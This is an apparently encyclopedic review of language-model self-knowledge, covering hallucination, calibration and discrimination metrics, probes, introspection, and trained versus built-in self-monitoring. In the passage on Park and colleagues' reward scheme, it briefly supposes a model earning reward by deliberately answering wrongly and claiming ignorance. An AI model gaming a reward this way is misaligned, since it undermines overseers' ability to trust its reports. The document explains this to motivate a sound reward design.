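# Self-knowledge in language models: built-in self-monitoring versus trained correctness prediction

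## What self-knowledge means for a language model

Self-knowledge in a language model is its capacity to judge its own knowledge, habits or internal processing correctly. It matters mainly because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state falsehoods as fluently as truths, an error called hallucination. A model that could identify its unreliable answers could withhold them, look the matter up or warn the user. Researchers disagree about what this requires. Some train a predictor on records of which answers were right, while others argue for a dedicated component that reads how the model stores its knowledge.

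Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small open model, which ocean the Java Trench is in, and it correctly answered the Indian Ocean in six attempts out of six. When they added an instruction to reply with facts and precision, the model answered "Pacific Ocean" and expressed no doubt. Such errors can also look confident by numerical measures. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, collected wrong answers to questions that models had shown they could answer, and found that between 10% and 40% of these answers counted as certain under the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain replies.

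To catch its mistake about the trench, the model would need to retain some information about the right answer, or about its own unreliability, as it processes the question. It would also need a further step that uses this information to change the reply. Whether either exists depends on how these systems work.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that stay fixed while the model is in use. Anything the model has learned about a subject, such as ocean trenches, is stored in these weights.

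The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. In the usual design, attention can draw only on earlier tokens. The hidden state just after an answer can therefore reflect the whole question and answer, while the hidden states of the question's tokens cannot reflect the answer.

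After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

These probabilities form the output distribution. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when lowered and flattens it when raised. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The next token is either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

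In this design, the weights act on the hidden states, but no component takes the weights as input, so the model cannot attend to them as it can to an earlier sentence.

A model's output distribution offers one simple sign of ignorance, because a guess can change when the question is repeated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) measure this consistency exactly for multiple-choice questions. They define output consistency as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Four options at 25% each give a consistency of 0. One option at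 97% and three at 1% each give about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, so a model that reliably picks the same wrong answer also scores high.

### Judging an answer and judging oneself

Psychologists use the word metacognition for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) separate monitoring, such as judging how likely one is to be right, from control, such as changing strategy because of that judgement. They found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and some papers apply the word to any model that revises its output when prompted to reflect. Confident error is mostly a problem of monitoring. A judgement made before retrieval, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing, can only concern what is in memory, whereas a judgement made afterwards can also draw on the answer.

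A system can monitor itself without a separate evaluation. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a person who must say whether something is moving left or right. The person receives a noisy internal signal and says "right" if it is positive and "left" if it is negative. In a first-order system, the same signal also determines confidence. A weak signal yields low confidence, but never below one half, because evidence favouring the other response would have produced that response. Such a system can therefore be unsure of a response but cannot conclude that the response was wrong.

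A second-order system judges its own response much as one would judge somebody else's decision. It combines the response with a second signal, which is related but not identical to the signal that produced the response. Suppose a person is judging the direction of motion, where rightward counts as +1 and leftward as −1. Both directions are equally likely, and each signal carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person has said "right", but the second signal reads −1. Based on that reading alone, there is a 12% chance that "right" was correct. The response is also evidence, because the first signal indicates the correct direction 84% of the time, and including it raises the chance to about 42%. The system therefore rates its response as probably wrong. If the two signals were always identical, it could never do so.

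Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the distinction to language models. They treat the log-probabilities of the model's answer tokens as the first-order signal. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the signal that produced the answer cannot also indicate that a different answer is better. The parallel with a two-way choice is imperfect, because the most probable of thousands of tokens may have a probability of only 30%, which is a sign that the answer is unreliable. But a low probability gives no reason to prefer another answer, and a wrong token with a probability of 95% gives no sign of error.

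Backward attention could let a model evaluate its answer a second time, because tokens after the answer can draw on both the question and the finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recognition rather than recall, since a person who can't recall a name may still see that a suggested one is wrong. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, doubted that models form this second evaluation unless they are prompted to do so or their architecture includes it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, defines metacognitive monitoring more broadly, as any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, with or without a second-order system behind it. Ordinary token probabilities meet that definition, so two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model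 has metacognition.

A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and the same record of its behaviour lacks. A second-order judgement does not require such access. A model that rereads its answer "Pacific Ocean" and rejects it has evaluated its own answer, but any other model that knew some geography could have done the same. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a definition by Comsa and Shanahan that requires a causal connection between the internal state and the description of it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a reply to them that requires privileged access as well. The disputed case was a model inferring its own temperature setting. High temperature makes text erratic, so a model can read its own erratic text and guess the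 setting correctly. The setting does help cause the model's description of it, but any reader of the text could make the same inference.

### Knowledge, habits and present states

Claims about self-knowledge can concern at least three different things. One is whether the model knows a particular fact, such as the location of the Java Trench. Papers define "knows" differently. *HACK* counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly in all six attempts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) instead defines a model as knowing something to the degree that a simple classifier can predict it from the hidden states, regardless of what the model answers.

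A model might also know how it tends to behave. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that, after further training on examples of insecure code, could state that the code they write is insecure. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes describing a disposition, such as how often one would answer yes across a family of questions, from simulating a single output. Skill at one kind of self-prediction does not seem to imply skill at another. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models on several kinds. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at naming a specific word in its upcoming reply, with 60% correct. But when it had to pick which of five phrasings of a question had produced one of its replies, it was correct 42% of the time, compared with 61% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

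The remaining object of self-knowledge is the model's current state, meaning what its hidden states represent when it is asked. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studies this through concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations to test whether the model can detect it. He sets four conditions for introspective awareness. First, the model's description of its state must be accurate. Second, the description must depend causally on that state, which rules out a model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training. Third, the state must influence the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely be in it. For example, if an experimenter stimulates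 the representation of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may simply have made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually study the first object, knowing a fact, by collecting a confidence figure with each answer and comparing the figures with the results. They use this comparison to assess calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

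The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is 0.

A common measure of discrimination is the type-2 AUROC, where "type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own response rather than about the world. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes how to build it from a curve that plots, for every confidence threshold, the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so a score of 0.5 is chance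 and 1 is perfect.

A model that gets seven of ten questions right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three wrong answers. All its answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 right-wrong pairs, all tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this model with two other imaginary models that get the same seven questions right. The last row follows a case from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

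| Stated confidence | ECE | Type-2 AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% on five right answers, 40% on the other two right and the three wrong | 0 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 100% on the seven right answers, 99% on the three wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last model is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew its pattern could spot every error. Real models are often overconfident too, though less severely, and their confidence helps identify errors without revealing all of them. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reached an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions even though its confidence exceeded its accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, also describes models as mostly overconfident when they state their confidence.

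AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends on how good the model is at the task. Somebody who guesses at random cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones by introspection, because the right ones are luck. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′. In a two-way choice, d′ measures how well a subject tells the two alternatives apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge, who used all the evidence, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in forming the confidence rating.

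Servajean and Servajean show why the correction matters. They asked three models whether somebody had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5 was plainly better at the task, with a d′ more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. The differences in efficiency were too small to be conclusive in practice, so GPT-5 was not clearly better at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors.

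The method does not suit open questions because they offer no two-way choice. Cacioli shows that applying the formula to them anyway pushes the ratio towards 1, regardless of how the model behaves. He instead uses a measure from information theory, shown in the table's last column, which gives the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. All these measures also depend on accurate marking. Cacioli's automatic scorer had failed to credit 53% of the answers from one model that human judges accepted. After he corrected the labels, the model that had ranked first of four on his measure fell to third.

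### Three senses of access

A language model's confidence score can come from its words, its output distribution, or a probe that a researcher applies to its hidden states. These sources can disagree, so a claim that a model "has access" to some information is ambiguous.

Self-knowledge may mean only that an outsider can decode information from the model's hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model replied "yes" to all 1,703 items in a test of validity, so its answers did not distinguish valid items from invalid ones. A probe on its hidden states still separated them with an AUROC of 0.964. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same items, which suggests that the decoded information was about the items and not private to the first model.

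The model has access in a stronger sense if its later computation uses the information. Showing this requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They corrupted the information about an answer, then restored the hidden state at the token just after the answer, which brought back the model's ability to detect errors. Probes could read similar information at several later tokens, but it had no causal role there.

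Access can also mean that the model can report the information. When the same Gemma model was shown its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it labelled 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones as correct. Reports can fail even when behaviour is reliable. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the rules it was following fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its other verbal self-reports were still more accurate than a probe of its hidden states, so it had not lost all access to the rules.

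## The argument for a dedicated self-monitoring computation

To train a probe that detects a model's errors, a researcher needs a set of answers marked right or wrong. The argument for a dedicated self-monitoring component starts from the doubt that such marks teach the probe what the model knows. No single paper seems to make the whole argument. Different authors, often with other aims, supply the parts, which fit together like this:

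1. A language model uses its weights to process a question but does not receive them as input.
2. A correctness label records whether an answer was right, not why.
3. A predictor fitted to such labels can therefore succeed by using things that merely accompany right answers, such as an easy topic.
4. These correlates stop working on new topics.
5. Reliable self-knowledge therefore needs a component that reads the stored knowledge itself.

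The first four steps have sources. The conclusion is a reconstruction, although several authors come near it.

### Support for the premises

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find no established evidence that language models have access to their own weights, and note that the weights are orders of magnitude larger than the text a model can take in at once. However, they are studying whether an AI system could keep improving itself without human help. To rewrite itself, a system needs to know much more about its own structure than it does to judge whether it can say where the Java Trench is.

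The claim about labels is nearly true by definition, because in the usual set-up the label is a single true-or-false value. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes this set-up formally. The label can even misrepresent what the model knows. One of the paper's examples is a dataset that lists "physics" as the only correct field for Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a predictor trained on many such items learns which topics have incomplete answer keys.

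Seo and colleagues also explain how a predictor can succeed without learning about the model. They separate information about the question, which any competent reader could extract, from information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can score well just by recognising history questions. It can also learn that the model is more likely to be right on questions with two options, because a guess is right half the time. Some tests of self-knowledge require only information about the question. For example, the SelfAware dataset counts "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model.

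To estimate the size of the effect, Seo and colleagues used sBERT to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. sBERT is a text encoder with 22.7 million weights, about 350 times smaller than Llama, and it received only the question. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. On ParaRel, a collection of facts, sBERT scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.89, so most of what looked like self-knowledge was available from the question alone.

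Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions came from different domains. The probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70, as the argument predicts, but sBERT fell further, to 0.58, so the probe's lead grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. The probe had relied heavily on topics, but it had also learned something about Llama that carried over to new domains. They treat the lead as the contribution of self-awareness. This is a rough measure, because a predictor has little room to improve on a question-only score that is already high.

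In other studies, probes often failed on new topics, but not always. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe on hidden states generalized to new datasets better than a predictor given only an encoding of the question. The probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) worked across two sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic to mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with a baseline that always picks the more common label. On unfamiliar datasets, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its lead over that baseline, while the probes for Gemma and for Qwen, an Alibaba model, did worse than the baseline on average.

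Hidden states do contain information about the particular model, at least in some cases. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that could estimate both how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it, using the same hidden states from before the model answered. These two measures diverged as GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, put more effort into reasoning. The predictions of a probe trained on the model's successes then matched human difficulty less closely, so the probe was probably not just recognising problems that look hard.

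*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the argument's conclusion explicitly. Nolte and colleagues call a system metacognitive if it uses a model of itself to regulate itself, and infer that metacognition requires such a self-model. Psychology has a similar idea. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, attributes to Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens the view that a "meta level" of the mind contains a model of the "object level" where ordinary thinking happens. But Nolte and colleagues allow a self-model to consist of statistics about the system's behaviour, and a predictor fitted to a record of right and wrong answers would meet that definition. Even if such predictors always failed on new topics, that would show only that something better is needed, not that the replacement must read the stored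 knowledge.

### Two designs

The disagreement is easier to see when the two designs are written as formulas:

c = g(h)

c = f(h, M)

Here c is the confidence that an answer is right, and h is a hidden state. The function g is an ordinary correctness predictor, which receives only h. The function f also receives M, a description of the knowledge the model has stored. M might be the weights, an index of learned facts, or a map of distances and densities in the model's representation space. Naphade and colleagues define a computation related to f(h, M), which they call weight introspection. It takes the model's weights and its probabilities for possible outputs, and is meant to work out how the weights shape the model's behaviour regardless of the current input.

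The formula doesn't require f to be part of the model, so an outsider with a copy of the weights could also compute it. A built-in component would have a practical advantage, because it would already work with the model's own representations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses this point to reinterpret studies in which models explained their own activations better than other models could. Another model first has to translate the activations into its own format, so the advantage follows from the architecture and is weak evidence of introspection.

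A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, shows what f(h, M) can look like. Each of its units has the value +1 or −1. The network stores a pattern by setting the weight between every two units to the product of their values in that pattern, and it adds these products together if it stores several patterns. The current state of the network then has an energy:

E = −½ Σ w(i,j) s(i) s(j), summed over all i ≠ j

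The state s corresponds to h, and the weights w correspond to M. Suppose a network of four units has stored pattern A, (+1, −1, +1, −1). The energy is −6 when the units are in pattern A and +2 when they are in pattern B, (+1, +1, −1, −1). A rule that classifies any state with an energy below −3 as familiar accepts A and rejects B. In *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007), the energy provides this signal before the network has settled on the stored pattern, so familiarity comes before recollection. The speed at which the energy falls can also serve as the signal, with 96% of the energy's storage capacity in a network of 1,000 units.

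### The objection from expressive power

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so M stays fixed as well. If M₀ is that fixed description, then f(h, M₀) varies only with h, and one can define an ordinary predictor that does the same job:

g*(h) = f(h, M₀)

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any such function. The four-unit Hopfield network has only 16 possible states, so someone could calculate all 16 energies once and list the familiar states. Looking up a state in that list would give the same answer as the energy rule, without using the weights. So for a model that never changes, g can in principle make any judgement that f can.

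This is the strongest objection to the argument, and it means that any advantage of f must lie in how a system learns. A network of 1,000 units has 2^1000 states, and no set of labels could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The energy formula needs no labels, except perhaps to set the threshold, and it applies in the same way to unlabeled patterns. It also keeps working when the network stores something new, whereas g* keeps giving the outputs that were right for M₀. Nobody has a formula as simple as Hopfield's energy for what language models know, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar holds for them.

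Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) prove in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that self-referential networks, which can change all of their own weights, can represent the same functions as networks with fixed weights and a changeable memory. A memory-based network can store every variable of a self-referential network in its memory and compute the same updates, if it is large enough. A self-referential network can imitate a memory-based one by leaving some of its variables unchanged. Training may still find good solutions more easily in one kind of network than in the other.

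These networks modify themselves rather than judge their own answers, so the result supports the objection only by analogy. The result also assumes a very large memory. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, while a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million. A hidden state can hold the information the question has activated, but not everything the model has stored.

### Testing the judge after the model's knowledge changes

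The objection depends on M staying fixed, which suggests a test. A researcher trains and freezes a judge, meaning whatever produces the confidence c, then adds facts to the model or deletes them. After confirming that the model's answers have changed, the researcher checks whether the judge's confidence changes with them.

Suppose a model can answer none of 100 questions about an invented town, and a researcher teaches it 50 of the answers, chosen at random. The taught and untaught questions share a topic and difficulty, so a judge that relies on those cues cannot tell them apart, and its AUROC will be about 0.5. A judge that draws on the model's knowledge should become more confident about the 50 taught answers. The Hopfield network passes a small version of this test. If it stores pattern B alongside A, the energy of B drops from +2 to −4, which is below the old threshold of −3, so the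 energy test now accepts B, while the written list of 16 verdicts still rejects it.

Passing the test would not prove that the judge uses M. Teaching a model changes its weights and therefore its hidden states, so g(h) may change too if h reflects what the model has just learned. A stricter test could separate the two designs by having the judge read the hidden state at a middle layer while the researcher alters only later layers. Later layers cannot influence earlier ones while the model reads the question, so h would stay the same and g(h) could not respond. The other design, f(h, M), could respond, provided that M covered the later layers and was up to date. If M were a separate summary that somebody had to rewrite after each change, it could become outdated just as a trained predictor does.

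Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ran an experiment close to the basic test. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the question-answer pairs in a dataset about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the dataset from 1.45% to 51.64%. Before and after this training, they asked the model in a separate conversation whether it knew each answer. They scored these yes-or-no reports with a version of d′ that is 0 when the reports don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The score was 0.23 before training and 0.20 afterwards, so learning the facts did not make the model better at reporting which answers it knew.

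Park and colleagues then trained the model to report its knowledge, using only ordinary trivia questions. Their method creates many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and moves the model towards the copies that earn the most reward. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 1 point for any answer it claimed not to know, and nothing for a wrong answer it claimed to know. If only honest reports were rewarded, the model could earn the reward by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming not to know. The training raised the score on trivia from 0.20 to 0.93. The score on the fictional events rose to 0.65, although the model had not been trained to report its knowledge of them.

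This is good evidence that training on one body of knowledge can improve self-reports about another. However, the model learned the fictional facts before the self-report training began, and its knowledge of them stayed roughly constant from then on. The experiment therefore tests generalisation, whereas the knowledge-change test asks whether a trained judge stays accurate when the model's knowledge later changes. The result might also reflect familiarity. The model could not have recognised the invented events from its original training, but the lessons may have made the taught questions familiar. It could then say "yes" to questions it had seen before without checking whether it could answer them.

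*Route to Remember* (2026) reports a signal that does survive a change of weights. The signal is the probability that the model assigns to a fixed six-token phrase declining to answer. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.944, and with an AUROC of 0.918 after the model was altered by an adapter, a set of added weights. But it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.516.

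That contrast exposes a weakness in the argument's conclusion. Reading M can at best reveal what a model has stored, and a model can store a falsehood as firmly as a truth. Yax and colleagues use this point to explain why trained confidence followed output consistency on unfamiliar questions. A model has access only to its own beliefs, so it may be unable to detect an error it holds consistently. Correctness labels have faults, but they add information about the world that M lacks. A component that reads stored knowledge might therefore be good at recognising when the model lacks an answer but still miss false answers it has stored.

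### Whether a finite system can describe itself

Yax and colleagues also give an informal argument that complete self-knowledge may be impossible. Suppose a system can store 100 bits and uses 80 of them for knowledge. A description of the limits of its knowledge has to fit in the remaining 20 bits. But a complete description must also cover itself, so 20 bits would have to account for all 100. They compare this to a map of the world that must also contain a full drawing of itself.

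Zhang and colleagues discuss quines, which seem to escape the problem. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere. It contains a template of itself and an instruction to print the template with a copy of the template inserted. The same text serves as both data and part of the printed program, so the quine does not need to store a second, complete copy of itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, generalises the trick. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. A program can therefore simulate its own operation for a limited number of steps.

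Finite size therefore does not rule out self-description, and counting bits is misleading when a system can generate a description instead of storing it. But a quine only reproduces its code, which is different from identifying which of its outputs are true. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not show that any existing language model contains such a structure.

Monitoring needs far less than a complete description. A yes-or-no mark for each of a million facts takes 125 kilobytes, although finding the right mark for a given question also requires some kind of index. Yax and colleagues accept that perfect self-knowledge may be out of reach and ask how close a system can get. Their argument does count against an ideal version of M, since any practical description has to leave things out. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system guided by a simplified model of itself may neglect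 whatever that model omits.

### Direct access and inference in human memory

Psychologists have faced a similar choice in explaining the feeling of knowing that comes before a memory is retrieved. According to OECS, Josef Hart showed in 1965 that people can use this feeling to reliably predict whether they will remember something. One explanation is trace access, in which the mind detects the memory itself. The other is cue inference, in which the mind estimates its chances of remembering from cues such as how familiar the question seems or how easily related ideas come to mind. Trace access resembles f(h, M), and cue inference resembles g(h).

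*Computer modeling of feelings and emotions*, a Russian account of a neural network model, is a clear case of trace access. It proposes a metamemory, or memory about memory, that holds a reference trace for each stored item. Identifying this trace produces the feeling of knowing. In fluent speech, the word follows too quickly for the speaker to notice the feeling, which becomes conscious only when retrieval stalls. The paper's example is a Chekhov story in which a man spends about a day trying to recall a surname until a chance hint reminds him of it.

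A feeling of this kind would help people decide how long to keep searching. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model in which the feeling tracks the strength of a memory. The model predicts that stronger memories come back faster when recall succeeds, and that people with a stronger feeling of knowing search for longer before giving up when it fails. Experiments that measured memory strength beforehand supported the model. But feelings of knowing also respond to how familiar the cue is, which may have nothing to do with progress in recall.

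Research on cue inference, much of it by Asher Koriat, weakens the case for a dedicated component. According to OECS, metacognitive feelings are reliable because people have experienced them alongside past successes and failures. A correctness predictor learns in a similar way. Human self-monitoring can also make the same kind of mistake as a predictor, for example when a hurried answer feels right because it came easily. If people manage reasonably well with learned cues, a model might too.

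Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose a mechanism that would detect a memory without retrieving it. Their theory divides each memory into a key, which works like an entry in a book's index, and a value, which holds the content. To recall something, the system compares a query q with every key k(n) and combines the values v(n) according to how well their keys match:

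α(n) = q · k(n)

recalled value = Σ α(n) v(n)

The match scores α are available before the system combines any values. A high score can therefore signal that memory contains something relevant even if the content does not come to mind. This would explain why, in an experiment by Reder, people took less time to say whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it.

The same mechanism would also produce mistakes. In experiments, making a question more familiar can strengthen people's feeling of knowing the answer without improving their recall. Gershman and colleagues suggest that familiar wording raises the overall match between query and keys without making the query more likely to match the right key. A question about the Java Trench might match the keys for several other trenches. If so, trace access and cue inference are less distinct than they first appear, because a system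 that checks its stored keys can still mistake a familiar subject for a known answer.

Attention in language models already matches queries with keys, but it compares tokens in the current text, not facts in the weights. It also normalises the scores so that they add up to 1, which discards their overall level. Two keys with scores of 5 and 0 receive the same attention as two keys with scores of 1 and −4. A monitor would therefore have to read the scores before normalisation to detect that nothing matches well.

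A monitor could also look in the weights. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a linear layer, a basic building block of neural networks, is equivalent to a key-value memory once it has been trained in the standard way. The keys are the inputs the layer received during training, and the values are the corrections that training made in response. In this sense every training input stays stored in the layer, although the layer may lose the ability to retrieve it. That complicates the deletion half of the knowledge-change test, because a monitor that reads the keys could report that a fact is present when the model can no longer produce it. To read them, the monitor would first have to recover the scores for how well the current input matches each key, since the layer outputs only the combined result.

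## Predictors trained on correctness labels

In most attempts to give language models self-knowledge, a researcher asks the model many questions, scores the answers, trains a predictor on the scores and tests it on new questions. This method uses no description of what the model has stored. The score for a question may be a single mark for right or wrong, or the fraction of attempts the model gets right. For example, a model that names the correct ocean for the Java Trench in six attempts out of ten would get 0.6. The predictor may be a probe on the hidden states of an unchanged model, or the researcher may train the probe together with an adapter, which changes the hidden states to suit the task. The test questions should come from topics left out of training, to limit the topic shortcuts described earlier.

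Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did an early version of this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguished two judgements. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The model sees the answer, so this is a question about the world, and the model could judge anyone's answer the same way. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. P(IK) is the closer parallel to a feeling of knowing.

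An added output layer estimated P(IK) by turning the hidden state at the end of a question into one probability. It was trained to predict the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. After the largest model was trained on trivia alone, its estimates helped separate the arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these unfamiliar tasks.

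P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a text relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, although training had used only questions without added context. A memorised list of easy topics could not produce this rise, because a hint does not change the topic. But an outside reader who saw the hint might also raise their estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly.

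Kadavath and colleagues warned in a footnote that a model might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer. They partly addressed the problem by comparing two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the advantage was small enough that general difficulty could account for much of the result.

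### What the training teaches

Yax and colleagues examined what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and three collections of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five dataset variants in all. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so that success depended mostly on recall and a single pass gave the exact probability of every option.

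Yax and colleagues divided the questions by category, keeping about 90% for training. The medical judges were trained on questions about surgery, pharmacology and 16 other categories, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. For the academic questions, the held-out subjects were computer science, history and philosophy. To keep the two parts similarly difficult, the researchers searched 10,000 random divisions for one that gave the models about the same accuracy on both. The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It covered multiplication by a one-digit number, while training included addition, subtraction and multiplication by longer numbers.

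The judge consisted of a copy of the model with an adapter and a linear probe on its final hidden state. It saw the question and the options, and its confidence was:

c = σ(v · t)

Here t is the final hidden state, v is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusted v and the adapter to minimise the loss:

loss = √ mean[(c − a)²]

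The target a is the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The adapter changed the copy so much that it could no longer answer questions, so the judge was a separate network that predicted how well the original would do. But it had started with the original's weights, and could in principle still work out a likely answer and detect how settled that answer was.

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and datasets, these figures had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, which is almost none. The trained probes reached 0.73 on the held-out categories. This difference doesn't measure how much self-knowledge the training created, because the source of the confidence figures also changed, from the model's written answer to a probe's output. An untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline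 because its output is arbitrary. The models tuned to follow instructions also received the request as raw text, without their usual chat format, which may have lowered their scores.

### Accuracy nearby and consistency further away

A correlation of 0.73 could reflect knowledge of which answers are right, or only of how settled the model is on an answer. Confident errors separate the two. In the earlier example of output consistency, a model gave 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01. The entropy of its answer distribution is:

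H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168

Dividing by ln 4 (about 1.386) gives 0.12, so output consistency is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The following cases show how the two quantities can differ.

| Probabilities over four options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
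| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

On the held-out medical questions, the confidence of the judge for Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Confidence plotted against accuracy formed a U, high for questions the model almost always got right, lower for questions of middling accuracy, and high again for many it almost always got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess. To go lower, the judge would have had to detect that the model's favourite option was wrong.

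The loss function helps explain this pattern. Suppose a judge can detect consistency but can't tell a confident error from a confident right answer. If 80% of the questions in the table's first two rows are in the first row, the average accuracy across both is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. The judge minimises its squared error by giving every question 78%, which badly overrates the 20% in the second row. Training for accuracy can therefore produce a judge that follows consistency whenever it has no better signal.

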